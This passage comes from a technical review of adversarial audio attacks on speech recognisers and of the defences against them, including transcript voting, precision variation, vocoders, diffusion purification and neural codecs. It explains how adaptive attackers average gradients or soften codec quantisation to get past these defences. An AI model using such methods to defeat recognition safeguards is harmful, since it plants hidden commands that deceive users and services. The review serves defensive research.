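Here f₁ to f_K are the recognisers, y_T is the attacker's sentence, and c sets how much success counts relative to loudness. The attacker computes a gradient for each recogniser and follows the average. A change that helps against one recogniser but hurts against another tends to cancel out, and changes that work against all of them remain. This requires gradients for every recogniser. An attacker can compute them for DeepSpeech and Kaldi, which are public, but not for the Google and Amazon services.

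Zeng and colleagues had no working joint attack to test, so they simulated its effect on the similarity scores. If two recognisers both output the planted command, their transcripts agree as closely as they would on ordinary speech. So for each recogniser that the simulated attack fooled, the researchers drew a similarity score at random from the scores for ordinary recordings, and for the others they drew from the scores for real adversarial recordings.

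When a simulated attack fooled three of the four recognisers, a detector trained only on real attacks caught between 30% and 65% of cases, depending on which three were fooled. A detector trained on these simulated cases caught about 98%, but its false-alarm rate was 3.47%. If one recording in 10,000 were adversarial, that would mean roughly 350 false alarms for every attack caught. The simulation also assumes that the fourth recogniser's transcript is no closer to the attacker's sentence than before, whereas a real joint attack might move its transcript part of the way there. Comparing transcripts cannot reveal a perturbation that fools all four recognisers.

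Later work makes transfer seem more likely. Contrary to an earlier finding, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) reports that gradient-based audio attacks can transfer between recognisers. *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods* (2023) compares older attacks on commercial transcription services. An attack that hides commands in songs transferred better than two others, with an average transfer rate of 0.22, possibly because its perturbations are larger. These attacks each used a single recogniser to compute the perturbation, whereas the paper proposes an algorithm that attacks three recognisers together.

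### One recogniser at three precisions

Pizarro and colleagues also rely on disagreement, but they create it within a single recogniser by changing the format of the numbers in its neural network's calculations. FP32 uses 32 bits per number. FP16 and BF16 both use 16, but divide them differently between range and precision. Changing the format changes the rounding at every step. These small changes should leave the transcript of ordinary speech intact, but they might disrupt a perturbation tuned to one format.

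Their defence, Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP), picks one of the three formats at random for each recording. They tested it on CW attacks against 100 LibriSpeech recordings. The table covers the four recognisers they trained in FP32, the format the attacker also used to compute the perturbations. The first four columns of figures give the WER against the attacker's sentence, so a higher value is better for the defender. The last column gives the share of recordings that still produced the attacker's exact sentence when the format was chosen at random.

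| Recogniser | FP32 (%) | FP16 (%) | BF16 (%) | Random format (%) | Exact sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | 0 | 6.4 | 25.7 | 10.9 | 61 |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 0 | 22.0 | 34.2 | 18.5 | 59 |
| Transformer | 0 | 24.9 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 69 |
| Whisper | 0 | 79.5 | 66.1 | 47.3 | 56 |

For the CTC recogniser, a WER of 11% means that roughly nine in ten of the attacker's words were still in the transcript. Whisper's WER was much higher, at 47%, but more than half of the recordings still produced the planted sentence without an error. This is because the random format matches the attacker's about a third of the time, and the attack then works as if there were no defence. An attacker who can play the recording three times has a 70% chance of matching the format at least once.

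These scores also don't measure whether the original words were recovered. In experiments by Żelasko and colleagues, random noise disrupted most of the attacker's sentence but recovered almost none of the original. Pizarro and colleagues compared the attacked transcripts only with the attacker's sentence, so their results measure blocking but not recovery.

Merging the FP32, FP16 and BF16 transcripts with ROVER would probably make matters worse for the CTC recogniser, because the FP32 and FP16 transcripts both contain nearly all of the attacker's words and would outvote BF16 almost everywhere. Voting looks more promising for Whisper, where two of the three transcripts are missing most of the attacker's words, but ROVER would recover the speaker's sentence only if those two agree on the true words.

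PVP barely affects most recognisers' accuracy on ordinary speech. On LibriSpeech's clean test set, choosing the format at random changed the WER of the CTC, Transformer and Whisper models by at most 0.02 points. Pizarro and colleagues conclude that changing the format does not reduce accuracy. The WER of one of their sequence-to-sequence models did rise, from 2.92% to 3.84%, which is almost a third more errors. This happened because the model, trained in FP16, had a WER of 5.75% when it ran in BF16. A developer can avoid this by testing each format on ordinary speech first and leaving out any that does badly.

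### Precision as a detector

The detector version of PVP transcribes each recording in all three formats and averages the WERs between all pairs of transcripts to get a diversity score. Pizarro and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the scores of ordinary recordings, and the detector flags a recording whose score is unusual for that distribution.

The detector scored 0.91 to 0.98 (1 is perfect) for the CTC and sequence-to-sequence models on LibriSpeech, against both CW and an attack that hides its noise where speech masks it. It scored only 0.75 to 0.78 for the Transformer models and 0.77 to 0.86 for Whisper. MVP-EARS scored close to 1 on a similar scale, but with different recordings and a different target. The gap is still plausible, because three formats of one network have much more in common than DeepSpeech and Amazon's recogniser do.

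DistriBlock, an existing detector, did better than PVP on almost every model in the same experiment, scoring between 0.94 and 0.99. It measures how uncertain the recogniser is about each piece of text, so it needs the probabilities behind the transcript, which commercial services may not provide. PVP needs only the transcripts and took 0.08 seconds per recording.

Pizarro and colleagues carried out a joint attack on PVP, using the objective given above with the three formats in place of K different recognisers. The attack produced the planted sentence every time. On three German recognisers, its perturbations were only about 1 to 2.4 dB louder than those of the ordinary CW attack. Averaging the gradients solved the problem that had made the chained attacks fail, at least for versions of one network.

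Combining PVP with DistriBlock forced the attacker to add louder noise. For one German recogniser, the average ratio of speech to noise over short stretches of audio was 18.0 dB when the attacker had to get past PVP alone. It fell to 8.8 dB when the detector combined one DistriBlock score with the diversity score, and to −0.5 dB when it used DistriBlock scores from all three formats. In that last case the perturbation was about as strong as the speech, but the attack still succeeded every time, and the detector scored 0.47, no better than guessing. A person listening would easily notice so much noise, as Pizarro and colleagues argue, but a service that transcribes uploaded files may have no one listening.

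### Recognisers with a common ancestor

Multiversion programming depends on versions being developed independently, and many recognisers no longer are. Nafez and colleagues showed that perturbations computed on a public model also ruin the transcripts of private recognisers fine-tuned from it. Three services fine-tuned from Whisper could therefore fail together, even if each company used different training recordings.

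Further training does little to make such a recogniser different from the model it started from. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two public models on recordings of the Polish parliament and tested them during training. As the training data increased from 30 to 1,000 hours, the WER under attack fell by only four or five points, to about 82%, while the WER on ordinary speech improved steadily.

The attacks tested by Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, did not transfer even between two neighbouring versions of DeepSpeech, but they had a different goal. Zeng and colleagues counted success only if a second recogniser output the planted command, whereas Nafez and colleagues counted any damage to the transcript. CW also searches for the quietest perturbation that works, which leaves little margin if the network changes slightly. The newer attack keeps increasing the error within a fixed noise limit,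 an SNR of 27 dB. Nafez and colleagues did not test targeted attacks, so their results do not show that a planted command would transfer equally well.

The TransferBreaker defence fine-tunes the private recogniser on both adversarial and ordinary recordings. Some of the adversarial recordings come from attacking the public model alone, and others from jointly attacking it and the recogniser in training. Averaged over three languages and four models, this lowered WER under attacks made with the public model from 92.6% to 27.8%. WER on clean recordings was 18.9%, compared with 16.4% after ordinary fine-tuning, or about 2.5 more errors per hundred words.

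An attacker who knows the method can train a substitute recogniser in the same way and compute perturbations on it. For the Polish version of one Whisper model, perturbations from the public model gave a WER of 24.2%, and perturbations from a substitute trained on other data gave 44.1%. Nafez and colleagues then trained another recogniser with the same data and settings as the protected one but a different random seed. Its perturbations gave 48.6%, compared with 57.5% for perturbations from the protected recogniser itself. This result suggests that voters made by training one network several times with different seeds, though easy to produce, would still share much of their weakness.

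The same work includes a small joint attack on two related recognisers, the public Whisper model and a version hardened against perturbations computed on that model. On Polish speech, a perturbation computed on the public model alone gave a WER of 118.1% on the public model and 22.4% on the hardened one. A perturbation computed on both gave 70.0% and 63.3%, almost tripling the hardened model's WER while doing less damage to the public model. The two attacks adjust their steps differently, so the comparison is rough, but a single perturbation clearly did serious harm to both recognisers.

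Models of different designs may fail in different ways even when an attack disrupts all of them. Under attack, Whisper tends to repeat itself or invent fluent text. In one case it replaced a Portuguese sentence about a late train with a subtitle credit and a thank-you for watching. CTC models more often break words into misspelt fragments. A ROVER vote would remove many of Whisper's invented words if the other recognisers output no words in those slots. But if two of three recognisers output different wrong words and the third output the correct one, the vote would be a three-way tie.

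### Whether ROVER would hold up

Pizarro and colleagues reject combining different recognisers as impractical for speech. They argue that running several networks at once takes too much memory and time, and that combining transcripts of different lengths requires complex alignment.

The point about alignment is weak. ROVER has aligned transcripts since 1997, and the PVP detector itself has to align pairs of transcripts to calculate the WER between them. Running several recognisers takes more memory and time, but developers accept this for some purposes. López and Luque merged seven recognisers, and Petrocheilos and colleagues ran a two-recogniser vote on live speech. Memory may rule out several recognisers on a phone, but running them is an ordinary engineering requirement for a transcription service on a server.

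No published experiment seems to have tested whether such a vote would withstand an attacker who plans for it. MVP-EARS used different recognisers but was tested only with attacks on one of them and with simulated scores. Pizarro and colleagues ran a real joint attack, but on versions of one network and without a vote. Published results for systems that use ROVER across different recognisers cover only ordinary speech.

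An attacker would need to fool only a majority of the recognisers to plant a sentence in a ROVER transcript. With three recognisers, that means two, whereas evading a detector like MVP-EARS requires fooling all three. The attacker could choose the two that are easiest to fool together, such as two derived from the same public model. The defender's best choice would therefore be recognisers with different designs and training histories, a combination that also works best on ordinary speech.

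A useful experiment would run the joint attack on, for example, a CTC model and two unrelated encoder-decoder models, and measure the SNR at which the planted sentence wins the vote. If the perturbation had to be only one or two decibels louder than against a single recogniser, the extra recognisers would be worth having for their lower WER on clean speech but would add little security. If it had to be ten decibels louder, its amplitude would be about three times larger, which is a bigger increase than many defences achieve.

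## Learned enhancement and resynthesis before recognition

A defender can also keep a single recogniser and process the audio first to try to remove the perturbation. Since 2021 researchers have tried this with vocoders, trained denoisers, diffusion models and neural audio codecs. Almost all of these defences look effective against an attacker who ignores them, but most do much worse when the attacker computes gradients through both the defence and the recogniser.

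### Filtering a recording or generating it again

A filter works on the recording it receives. It splits the sound into frequencies, estimates how much of each is noise, and turns down the noisy ones, as the ASNR filter in Olivier and Raj's defence does. If X(f, t) is the strength of frequency f at time t, the output is

$$\hat S(f,t) = G(f,t)\,X(f,t), \qquad 0 \le G(f,t) \le 1$$

where the gain G is close to 1 for speech and close to 0 for noise. This removes a perturbation that lies mainly where the speech is weak. A perturbation at the same frequencies as the speech gets through, and the Imperceptible attack puts its noise exactly there. A filter can also remove speech, because quiet consonants such as "f" and "s" look much like noise.

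A generative model reduces the recording to a compact description, or adds heavy noise to it, and then produces a new waveform that resembles the speech it was trained on. A perturbation depends on small, precise changes to individual samples, and much of that detail is lost in the new waveform. But the model also has to fill in whatever the description leaves out, and it may do so incorrectly or produce artefacts that were absent from the recogniser's training data.

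Simple filters offer almost no protection against an attacker who knows about them. In *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested five such filters, including median smoothing and a low-pass filter, on recordings of single spoken digits. Accuracy on ordinary recordings stayed at 99% or 100%. Accuracy under a 100-step adaptive PGD attack was 1% with every filter, the same as with no defence.

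### A vocoder in front of the recogniser

Żelasko and colleagues tested a generative defence on DeepSpeech 2 and on Espresso, their encoder-decoder Transformer. Their vocoder, WaveGAN, converts the recording to a mel spectrogram, which gives the energy in a limited number of frequency bands at each moment. A neural network then generates a waveform to match the spectrogram. This network was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its output from real speech.

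They compared the vocoder with Gaussian noise at a sigma of 0.01, and also trained versions of both recognisers on noisy speech (Gaussian augmentation). The table gives WERs for a noise limit ε of 0.01. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, moves every sample by the full ε in one step, while PGD took seven smaller steps. The last two columns compare the transcripts under the Imperceptible attack with the true sentence and with the attacker's sentence. That attack's noise limit started at 0.01 for DeepSpeech 2 and at a far looser 0.75 for Espresso.

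| Recogniser and defence | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | Imperceptible, true (%) | Imperceptible, attacker's (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, none | 10.9 | 77.9 | 97.5 | 102.4 | 5.1 |
| Noise | 20.9 | 80.6 | 90.6 | 98.8 | 80.1 |
| Noise, noise-trained | 14.7 | 69.1 | 85.6 | 97.0 | 86.7 |
| Vocoder | 14.1 | 73.8 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 101.8 |
| Vocoder, noise-trained | 17.0 | 34.0 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 102.4 |
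| Espresso, none | 4.4 | 65.3 | 22.6 | 102.6 | 4.0 |
| Noise | 11.9 | 40.3 | 33.3 | 103.0 | 24.7 |
| Noise, noise-trained | 5.6 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 98.7 | 26.4 |
| Vocoder | 5.3 | 11.2 | 19.6 | 37.4 | 100.1 |
| Vocoder, noise-trained | 5.2 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 101.7 |

With added noise, the WER against the true sentence stayed at about 100% under the Imperceptible attack for every recogniser and training method tested. The noise did disrupt the attacker's sentence on DeepSpeech 2, but about three quarters of the attacker's words survived on Espresso.

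The vocoder did much better on both counts. For the noise-trained Espresso, it lowered the WER against the true sentence to 15.8% and raised the WER on clean speech by 0.8 points. The vocoder's artefacts affected DeepSpeech 2 more, but retraining it on noisy and resynthesised speech lowered its clean WER to 11.3%, close to the original 10.9%.

All of these vocoder results are for an attacker who cannot see the vocoder. Żelasko and colleagues also tested the noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 against attacks whose gradients passed through the vocoder. The WER under PGD rose from 32.1% to 76.7%. Under the Imperceptible attack, the WER against the true sentence rose from 37.2% to 97.6%, so the defence no longer recovered what the speaker had said. It still blocked the attacker's planted sentence, against which the WER was 93.0%. They did not repeat the test on Espresso because the larger model required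 too much computation, so there is no adaptive result to compare with the 15.8%.

The PGD column also needs some caution, because seven PGD steps did less damage to the undefended Espresso than a single FGSM step, although PGD is the stronger attack and should do more. When Żelasko and colleagues retrained Espresso without label smoothing, a common technique that discourages overconfident predictions, PGD became the more damaging attack, at 58.6% against 22.2% for FGSM. The low PGD figure for the standard model is therefore probably due more to a weakness in the attack than to Espresso's robustness.

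In a later experiment, the protection depended heavily on the vocoder. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Mehlman, Sreeram and colleagues, 2022) compared WaveGAN with MelGAN, a similar generator, and fine-tuned DeepSpeech 2 on the output of each. Under a 100-step PGD attack, WaveGAN lowered the WER from 85.6% to 39.2%, and MelGAN only from 87.9% to 84.2%. WER on clean speech rose from 12.7% to 17.6% with WaveGAN and from 11.0% to 14.8% with MelGAN.

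Unlike MelGAN, WaveGAN takes a random vector as an extra input. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that this randomness varies the gradients the attacker sees from step to step. When they added noise to MelGAN's spectrogram, its WER under attack fell from 84.2% to 52.4%. An attacker who averaged five gradients per step raised it to 63.3%. They do not report this averaging attack for WaveGAN, so some of its advantage may come from gradients that are hard to follow.

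That might also explain why the two groups' results differ. At the same ε of 0.01, Mehlman and colleagues measured a WER of 41.7% with WaveGAN after 100 steps of PGD, whereas Żelasko and colleagues measured 76.7% after only seven steps through the vocoder. However, the recognisers were trained differently, and the two groups may also have handled the random input differently.

### Training a denoiser on attacks

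Unlike a vocoder, a denoising network can learn about adversarial noise directly, by training on pairs of attacked and clean recordings. In *Perceptual-based deep-learning denoiser as a defense against adversarial attacks on ASR systems*, Sreeram, Mehlman and colleagues (2021) trained a stand-alone denoiser with a loss modelled on human hearing. They reported more robustness without worse performance on ordinary speech. But they tested it on Kenansville, an attack that uses no gradients from the recogniser, so the result doesn't show how the denoiser would perform against a white-box attacker.

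Joshi, Kataria and colleagues (2022), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Hybrid Speech Recognition using Joint Adversarial Fine-tuning*, made every attack adaptive. Their recogniser was a hybrid system, in which a neural network scores the speech sounds in each frame and a separate decoder searches for the most likely words. They put TasNet, a network originally designed to separate voices, in front of the recogniser. They attacked the LibriSpeech training recordings and stored the results, then trained TasNet to turn each attacked recording back into the original.

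A denoiser trained this way has seen only old attacks, and a new attack can take it into account. The second stage of training therefore generated fresh attacks on the denoiser and recogniser together. Writing g for the denoiser, φ for its parameters and f for the recogniser, the objective is

$$\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L\big(f(g_\phi(x+\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

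The inner maximisation uses seven steps of PGD to search for the most harmful perturbation, and the outer minimisation adjusts the denoiser to withstand it. Joshi and colleagues also adjusted the recogniser in one version and froze it in another. The table gives their results on 100 LibriSpeech recordings at ε = 0.01. Every defended version also adds very faint random noise.

| Version | Clean WER (%) | PGD, 7 steps (%) | PGD, 500 steps (%) | Attacker's sentence, 500 steps (%) |
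|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.53 | 63.63 | 97.81 | 40.71 |
| Noise only | 4.78 | 65.68 | 101.41 | 16.37 |
| Denoiser, stored attacks | 4.63 | 40.61 | 94.05 | 55.40 |
| Recogniser fine-tuned, no denoiser | 4.97 | 40.42 | 68.84 | 91.07 |
| Denoiser and recogniser fine-tuned | 5.17 | 12.19 | 62.36 | 97.94 |
| Denoiser fine-tuned, recogniser frozen | 5.70 | 10.29 | 25.40 | 100.05 |

The denoiser trained only on stored attacks gave almost no protection against 500 steps of PGD. Fine-tuning it on fresh attacks, with the recogniser frozen, reduced the WER to 25.40%, and the attacker's sentence no longer appeared in the transcripts. It also raised the WER on clean speech by 1.17 points, or about one extra error per hundred words. Joshi and colleagues had frozen the recogniser partly to protect its accuracy on ordinary speech, yet this version had the highest clean WER of all.

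The two fine-tuned denoisers looked equally good against seven-step attacks, but against 500-step attacks one had a WER of 62% and the other 25%. Both had trained on seven-step attacks, so the seven-step test resembled their training. Even the better one failed against much louder noise, with a WER of 82.84% at ε = 0.1, although a listener would easily hear a perturbation of that size.

Wu and colleagues later tried a similar method on spoken digits. With a denoiser trained on stored attacks, their classifier recognised 98% of ordinary digits and 1% of digits under 70 steps of adaptive PGD. After joint fine-tuning with the classifier frozen, it recognised 90% and 41%. This confirms that a denoiser gets its robustness from fine-tuning. However, Wu and colleagues had a competing defence, and they fine-tuned for only 1,000 steps.

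### Adding noise and removing it with a diffusion model

The competing defence was AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns recordings into random noise. To generate speech from nothing, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. AudioPure starts from the suspect recording instead, adds only a small amount of noise, and then has the model remove it. If x is the input and z is standard Gaussian noise, the recording after n noising steps is

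$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\,z, \qquad \bar\alpha_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-\beta_i)$$

The β values set how much noise each step adds. In DiffWave, the diffusion model that AudioPure uses, they rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 200 steps. AudioPure normally takes three steps, after which ᾱ is about 0.9994 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.024. That is roughly twelve times the limit of 0.002 on each sample of the perturbation in the main experiments.

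Wu and colleagues give a theoretical reason why this should help. Let p_t be the distribution of ordinary recordings after noising for time t, and q_t that of adversarial ones. Then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) \le 0$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence on the left measures how different the two distributions are. It can only shrink as noise accumulates, so the two kinds of recording become harder to tell apart. The noise also makes it harder to distinguish recordings of different words, and the theorem does not specify the point at which the perturbation is gone but the speech remains.

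Wu and colleagues tested AudioPure with a classifier that recognises ten spoken digits. It lowered accuracy on ordinary recordings from 100% to 97%. Under 100 steps of adaptive PGD, accuracy was 84% with AudioPure, compared with 1% for the undefended classifier and 71% for one trained on adversarial recordings. The attack used full gradients through AudioPure's noising and denoising steps, and averaging gradients over more random draws barely changed the result. AudioPure is therefore one of the better-tested defences of its kind, though the task was very easy.

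The best number of diffusion steps depends on the attack. The table shows accuracy under ten-step PGD for different noise limits and numbers of diffusion steps.

| Noise limit ε | 1 step (%) | 2 steps (%) | 3 steps (%) | 5 steps (%) | 10 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 94 | 90 | 89 | 84 | 67 |
| 0.004 | 76 | 89 | 86 | 83 | 66 |
| 0.008 | 27 | 70 | 85 | 84 | 68 |
| 0.016 | 0 | 21 | 53 | 69 | 63 |

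One step works best against the quietest attack but doesn't help against the loudest. Ten steps give similar accuracy at every attack loudness, because the defence itself then causes most of the errors. A defender has to choose a setting without knowing how loud an attack will be, and that setting also applies to recordings nobody has attacked. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) proposes varying the strength for each recording, but for detecting synthetic voices rather than for transcription.

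Sentences were much harder than digits. In *Detecting and Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kühne, Kitchen and colleagues (2024) put the same type of purifier in front of DeepSpeech and tested it on 900 English sentences from Mozilla's Common Voice. They used CW to plant a sentence such as "open all doors". The table covers the 300 longest recordings, which last six to seven seconds. It gives the character error rate, which is calculated like WER but on letters instead of words.

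| Diffusion steps | Clean character errors (%) | Character errors under attack (%) | Exact planted sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9 | 75.3 | 94.3 |
| 1 | 26.0 | 64.4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 35.2 | 60.0 | 0 |
| 3 | 42.1 | 56.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 52.5 | 55.6 | 0 |

Two steps blocked the attacks, and Kühne and colleagues conclude that this is a complete defence, but 60% of the characters were still wrong under attack. Errors on ordinary speech also rose from 13.9% to 35.2%. Few users would accept transcripts with that many errors. With five steps, attacked and ordinary recordings were transcribed almost equally badly.

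The attack was not adaptive either, since CW optimised the perturbations only for DeepSpeech. Faint random noise alone stops most such perturbations, so the diffusion model may have contributed little to the fall from 94.3% to 0.03% after a single step.

The heavy damage to ordinary speech may come from the model's training data. Both groups used a published version of DiffWave that generates speech without a text or spectrogram to guide it, and that version appears to have been trained on spoken digits. A model trained on long sentences might do better. WavePurifier, a later method that purifies in several stages, is meant for longer utterances.

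Kühne and colleagues also used the purifier to detect attacks, by transcribing each recording before and after purification and raising an alarm if the transcripts differed too much. This detected between 94% and 98% of the attacks, depending on sentence length, but also flagged 19% to 24% of ordinary recordings. Zeng and colleagues' detector, which compares different recognisers, had false-alarm rates below 2%. The diffusion detector is also slow, taking 8.4 seconds on a consumer graphics card to process the longest recordings, which is longer than the recordings themselves.

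### Attacking the enhancement model itself

The enhancement model that protects the recogniser is also a neural network, and an attacker can target it directly. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, added a perturbation to noisy recordings so that the enhanced output contained a different sentence. Traditional filters can hardly do this because they only turn existing sound up or down, whereas a network powerful enough to rebuild damaged speech can also produce speech that was not in the recording.

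They compared three models built on nearly the same network. One maps the noisy spectrogram directly to a clean one, another predicts a mask to multiply it by, and the third is a diffusion model that generates clean speech step by step with fresh random noise. The attacker knew the model fully, kept the perturbation's energy within a fixed limit, and shaped it so that the existing sound would help hide it. Whisper then transcribed the model's output, and the WER against the attacker's sentence measures how well the attack worked.

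At the same budget and masking setting, the WER against the attacker's sentence was 20% for the direct model, 23% for the mask model and 80% for the diffusion model, so about four fifths of the attacker's words came through the first two. The attack on the diffusion model was also louder, at an SNR of 7.9 dB compared with 12.9 dB for the others. The direct model resisted quieter perturbations better. Its WER rose to 45% at 21 dB, and the attack failed at 32 dB. The recordings already contained background noise, which probably made the perturbation easier to hide.

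The random noise accounts for part of the diffusion model's resistance. In a test without limits on loudness, its WER against the attacker's sentence was 47%. When Makarov and colleagues fixed the random noise in advance, the attack became easier and the WER fell to 27%. A real attacker cannot fix the defender's random numbers but can average gradients over many draws. Makarov and colleagues do not report trying this, so the diffusion model's advantage might be smaller against an attacker who did.

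Their error rates are averages over five versions of Whisper. The attack changed the speech itself, without using Whisper's gradients. This matters when one enhancement model feeds several recognisers and ROVER combines their transcripts. An attacker who controls the enhancement model's output can make every recogniser transcribe the same planted sentence, and ROVER would then choose it by a large majority. Giving each recogniser its own enhancement model, or sending one of them the raw audio, would avoid this.

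### Codecs that look robust

*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) shows how much the effectiveness of such a defence can depend on the attack. A neural codec compresses speech by turning short stretches of it into lists of numbers and replacing each list with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. Each further codebook encodes the error left by the previous ones, and a decoder rebuilds the waveform. Using few codebooks gives a coarse reconstruction, which may discard the perturbation along with some of the speech, while using many preserves both.

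They placed three neural codecs, EnCodec, DAC and Mimi, in front of the base version of Whisper and a CTC recogniser, wav2vec 2.0. The first attack, ordinary PGD on the recogniser alone with ε = 0.001, raised Whisper's WER from 5.25% to 38.46%. The neural codecs reduced it to between 8.94% and 11.07%, while two conventional formats, MP3 and Opus, reduced it only to 19% to 20%. On wav2vec 2.0 the attack was mild, giving a WER of 10.06%, and MP3 raised this to 17.51%. A medium number of codebooks often worked best for the neural codecs.

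The second attack accounted for the codec. Choosing the nearest codebook entry has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the choice unchanged. Prescott and colleagues first used the standard remedy, the straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if the codec left its input unchanged. They averaged these gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input. At ε = 0.005, Whisper's WER was only about 7% with any of the three codecs.

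That figure should have raised suspicion, because the attacker knew more than in the first experiment and could add five times as much noise, yet did less damage. The perturbations from the first attack were still within the new limit, so a competent adaptive attack would have done at least as much damage. This attack evidently failed to find harmful perturbations that existed. A codec changes the waveform far more than a mild filter does, so treating it as the identity function is a poorer approximation.

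The third attack replaced the hard choice with a weighted average of all codebook entries. With r for the numbers to encode and e_j for the entries, the weight of entry j is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-\|r-e_j\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_{\ell}\exp(-\|r-e_\ell\|^2/\tau)}$$

When the temperature τ is high, many entries contribute to the average, and a small change in the audio shifts it smoothly. As τ falls, the nearest entry takes almost all the weight. The attack gradually lowers τ, so it starts with usable gradients and ends with a close approximation of the real codec. Prescott and colleagues used this softened version only to compute the perturbation, which they then tested on the unmodified codec.

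At ε = 0.005, this attack produced substantially higher WERs than the other two when the codec used few or a medium number of codebooks, and the apparent advantage of a medium number largely vanished. A developer who chose the codec setting based on the first experiment would have relied on a benefit that held only against attackers unaware of the codec. The third attack may not be the strongest possible, since Prescott and colleagues used one schedule for τ throughout rather than tuning it to each codec.

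The same doubt applies to the older results for vocoders and diffusion models on whole sentences, which have had few or no adaptive tests. Attackers also do not always need to adapt to the defence. Nafez and colleagues report that, for large recognisers fine-tuned from public models, preprocessing often fails even against perturbations computed on the public model, and that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary speech.

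## Noise, enhancement and ROVER in one defence

The defences so far either compare several recognisers or clean the audio once before a single recogniser transcribes it. Olivier and Raj, who presented their defence at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2021, transcribe many noisy copies of the same recording and merge the results. The defence has four steps:

1. Make 16 copies of the incoming recording and add different random noise to each.
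2. Run each copy through the ASNR filter, which removes part of the noise (optional).
3. Transcribe all 16 copies with one recogniser.
4. Merge the transcripts with ROVER, which outputs the most common word in each slot.

In symbols,

$$t_i = f\big(h(x+\varepsilon_i)\big), \quad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad t=\mathrm{ROVER}(t_1,\dots,t_{16})$$

where x is the recording, which may contain an attack, ε_i is the noise added to copy i, h is the filter (if there is one), and f is the recogniser.

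Fiscus merged transcripts from different systems, whereas here all sixteen transcripts come from one network and only the noise added to the audio varies. Only one model has to fit in memory, and the sixteen noisy copies can usually go through it in a single batch. But any mistake the network makes regardless of the noise will appear in all sixteen transcripts.

The defence has two versions. In the trained version, the developer fine-tunes the recogniser on noisy speech and leaves out the filter. The off-the-shelf version uses the filter instead, for cases where the developer cannot retrain the recogniser.

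Olivier and Raj also give ROVER the timing of each word, which *rover* lists as an optional aid to alignment. They tested two recognisers, DeepSpeech 2 and a Transformer. DeepSpeech 2 is a CTC model, so its output shows fairly precisely in which frame each letter occurs. The Transformer has no frame-by-frame output, so they used the stretch of audio the network had weighted most heavily for each word as that word's position. They consider this less precise and think it could be improved, so the Transformer's results might be slightly worse than they need to be.

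### How loud the noise is

The paper's sigma values are inconsistent. The results tables give 0.01 and 0.02, but the description of the experiments gives 0.1 and 0.2, with corresponding SNRs of 10 to 14 dB and 7 to 11 dB for most recordings.

The smaller values are almost certainly correct. At 10 to 14 dB, speech has about three to five times the amplitude of the noise. If sigma is 0.01, the speech has an average amplitude of 0.03 to 0.05 on the usual scale from −1 to 1, which is normal for someone reading aloud. If sigma were 0.1, the average would be 0.3 to 0.5, and the louder syllables would go far beyond the ends of the scale. The decibel ranges are only approximate, since doubling sigma should lower the SNR by 6 dB but the two ranges are 3 dB apart.

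Noise at this level is plainly audible, but nobody hears it because the noisy copies exist only inside the system. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed has to make much quieter changes to the audio.

A fixed sigma affects quiet recordings more than loud ones. If someone's speech is recorded at half the amplitude, the same noise gives an SNR 6 dB lower. For this reason, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* that studies should state how they set the volume of their recordings and express distances in decibels relative to the signal. A developer could bring every recording to the same volume before adding the noise, which would at least spread the damage more evenly.

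### Why the filter comes after the noise

Running the filter after the noise is added restores some of the speech quality. If the filter ran first, the recogniser would still have to transcribe very noisy speech.

Filtering out the noise does not remove the protection. The defence works to the extent that noisy copies of an attacked recording are statistically hard to tell apart from noisy copies of the original. Applying the same filter to both cannot make them easier to tell apart, because the filter's only input is the noisy audio.

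Park and colleagues point out that any processing after the noise is added becomes part of the smoothed system, so results for a recogniser with one filter don't carry over to the same recogniser with another. In their experiments with spoken keywords, the smoothed classifier gave a correct label with a mathematical guarantee for 92.25% of recordings, but for only 80.05% when they added the small step of clipping the noisy samples to the range from −1 to 1.

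### The ASNR filter

Scalart and Filho (1996), in *Speech enhancement based on a priori signal to noise estimation*, designed the filter for recordings from a single microphone, with a low enough computational load for real-time use. The name ASNR refers to the *a priori* signal-to-noise ratio, which is the ratio of speech power to noise power at one frequency and one moment:

$$\xi(f,t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|S(f,t)|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,|N(f,t)|^2}$$

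S is the speech and N the noise. The filter multiplies the noisy spectrum X(f, t) by the gain

$$G(f,t)=\frac{\xi(f,t)}{1+\xi(f,t)}$$

This is the Wiener gain, which minimises the expected squared error. With a gain of G, the filter removes a fraction 1 − G of the speech amplitude and passes a fraction G of the noise amplitude. If the speech has power P_S and the noise has power P_N, the expected squared error is (1 − G)²P_S + G²P_N. Setting the derivative to zero gives G = P_S/(P_S + P_N), which equals ξ/(1 + ξ).

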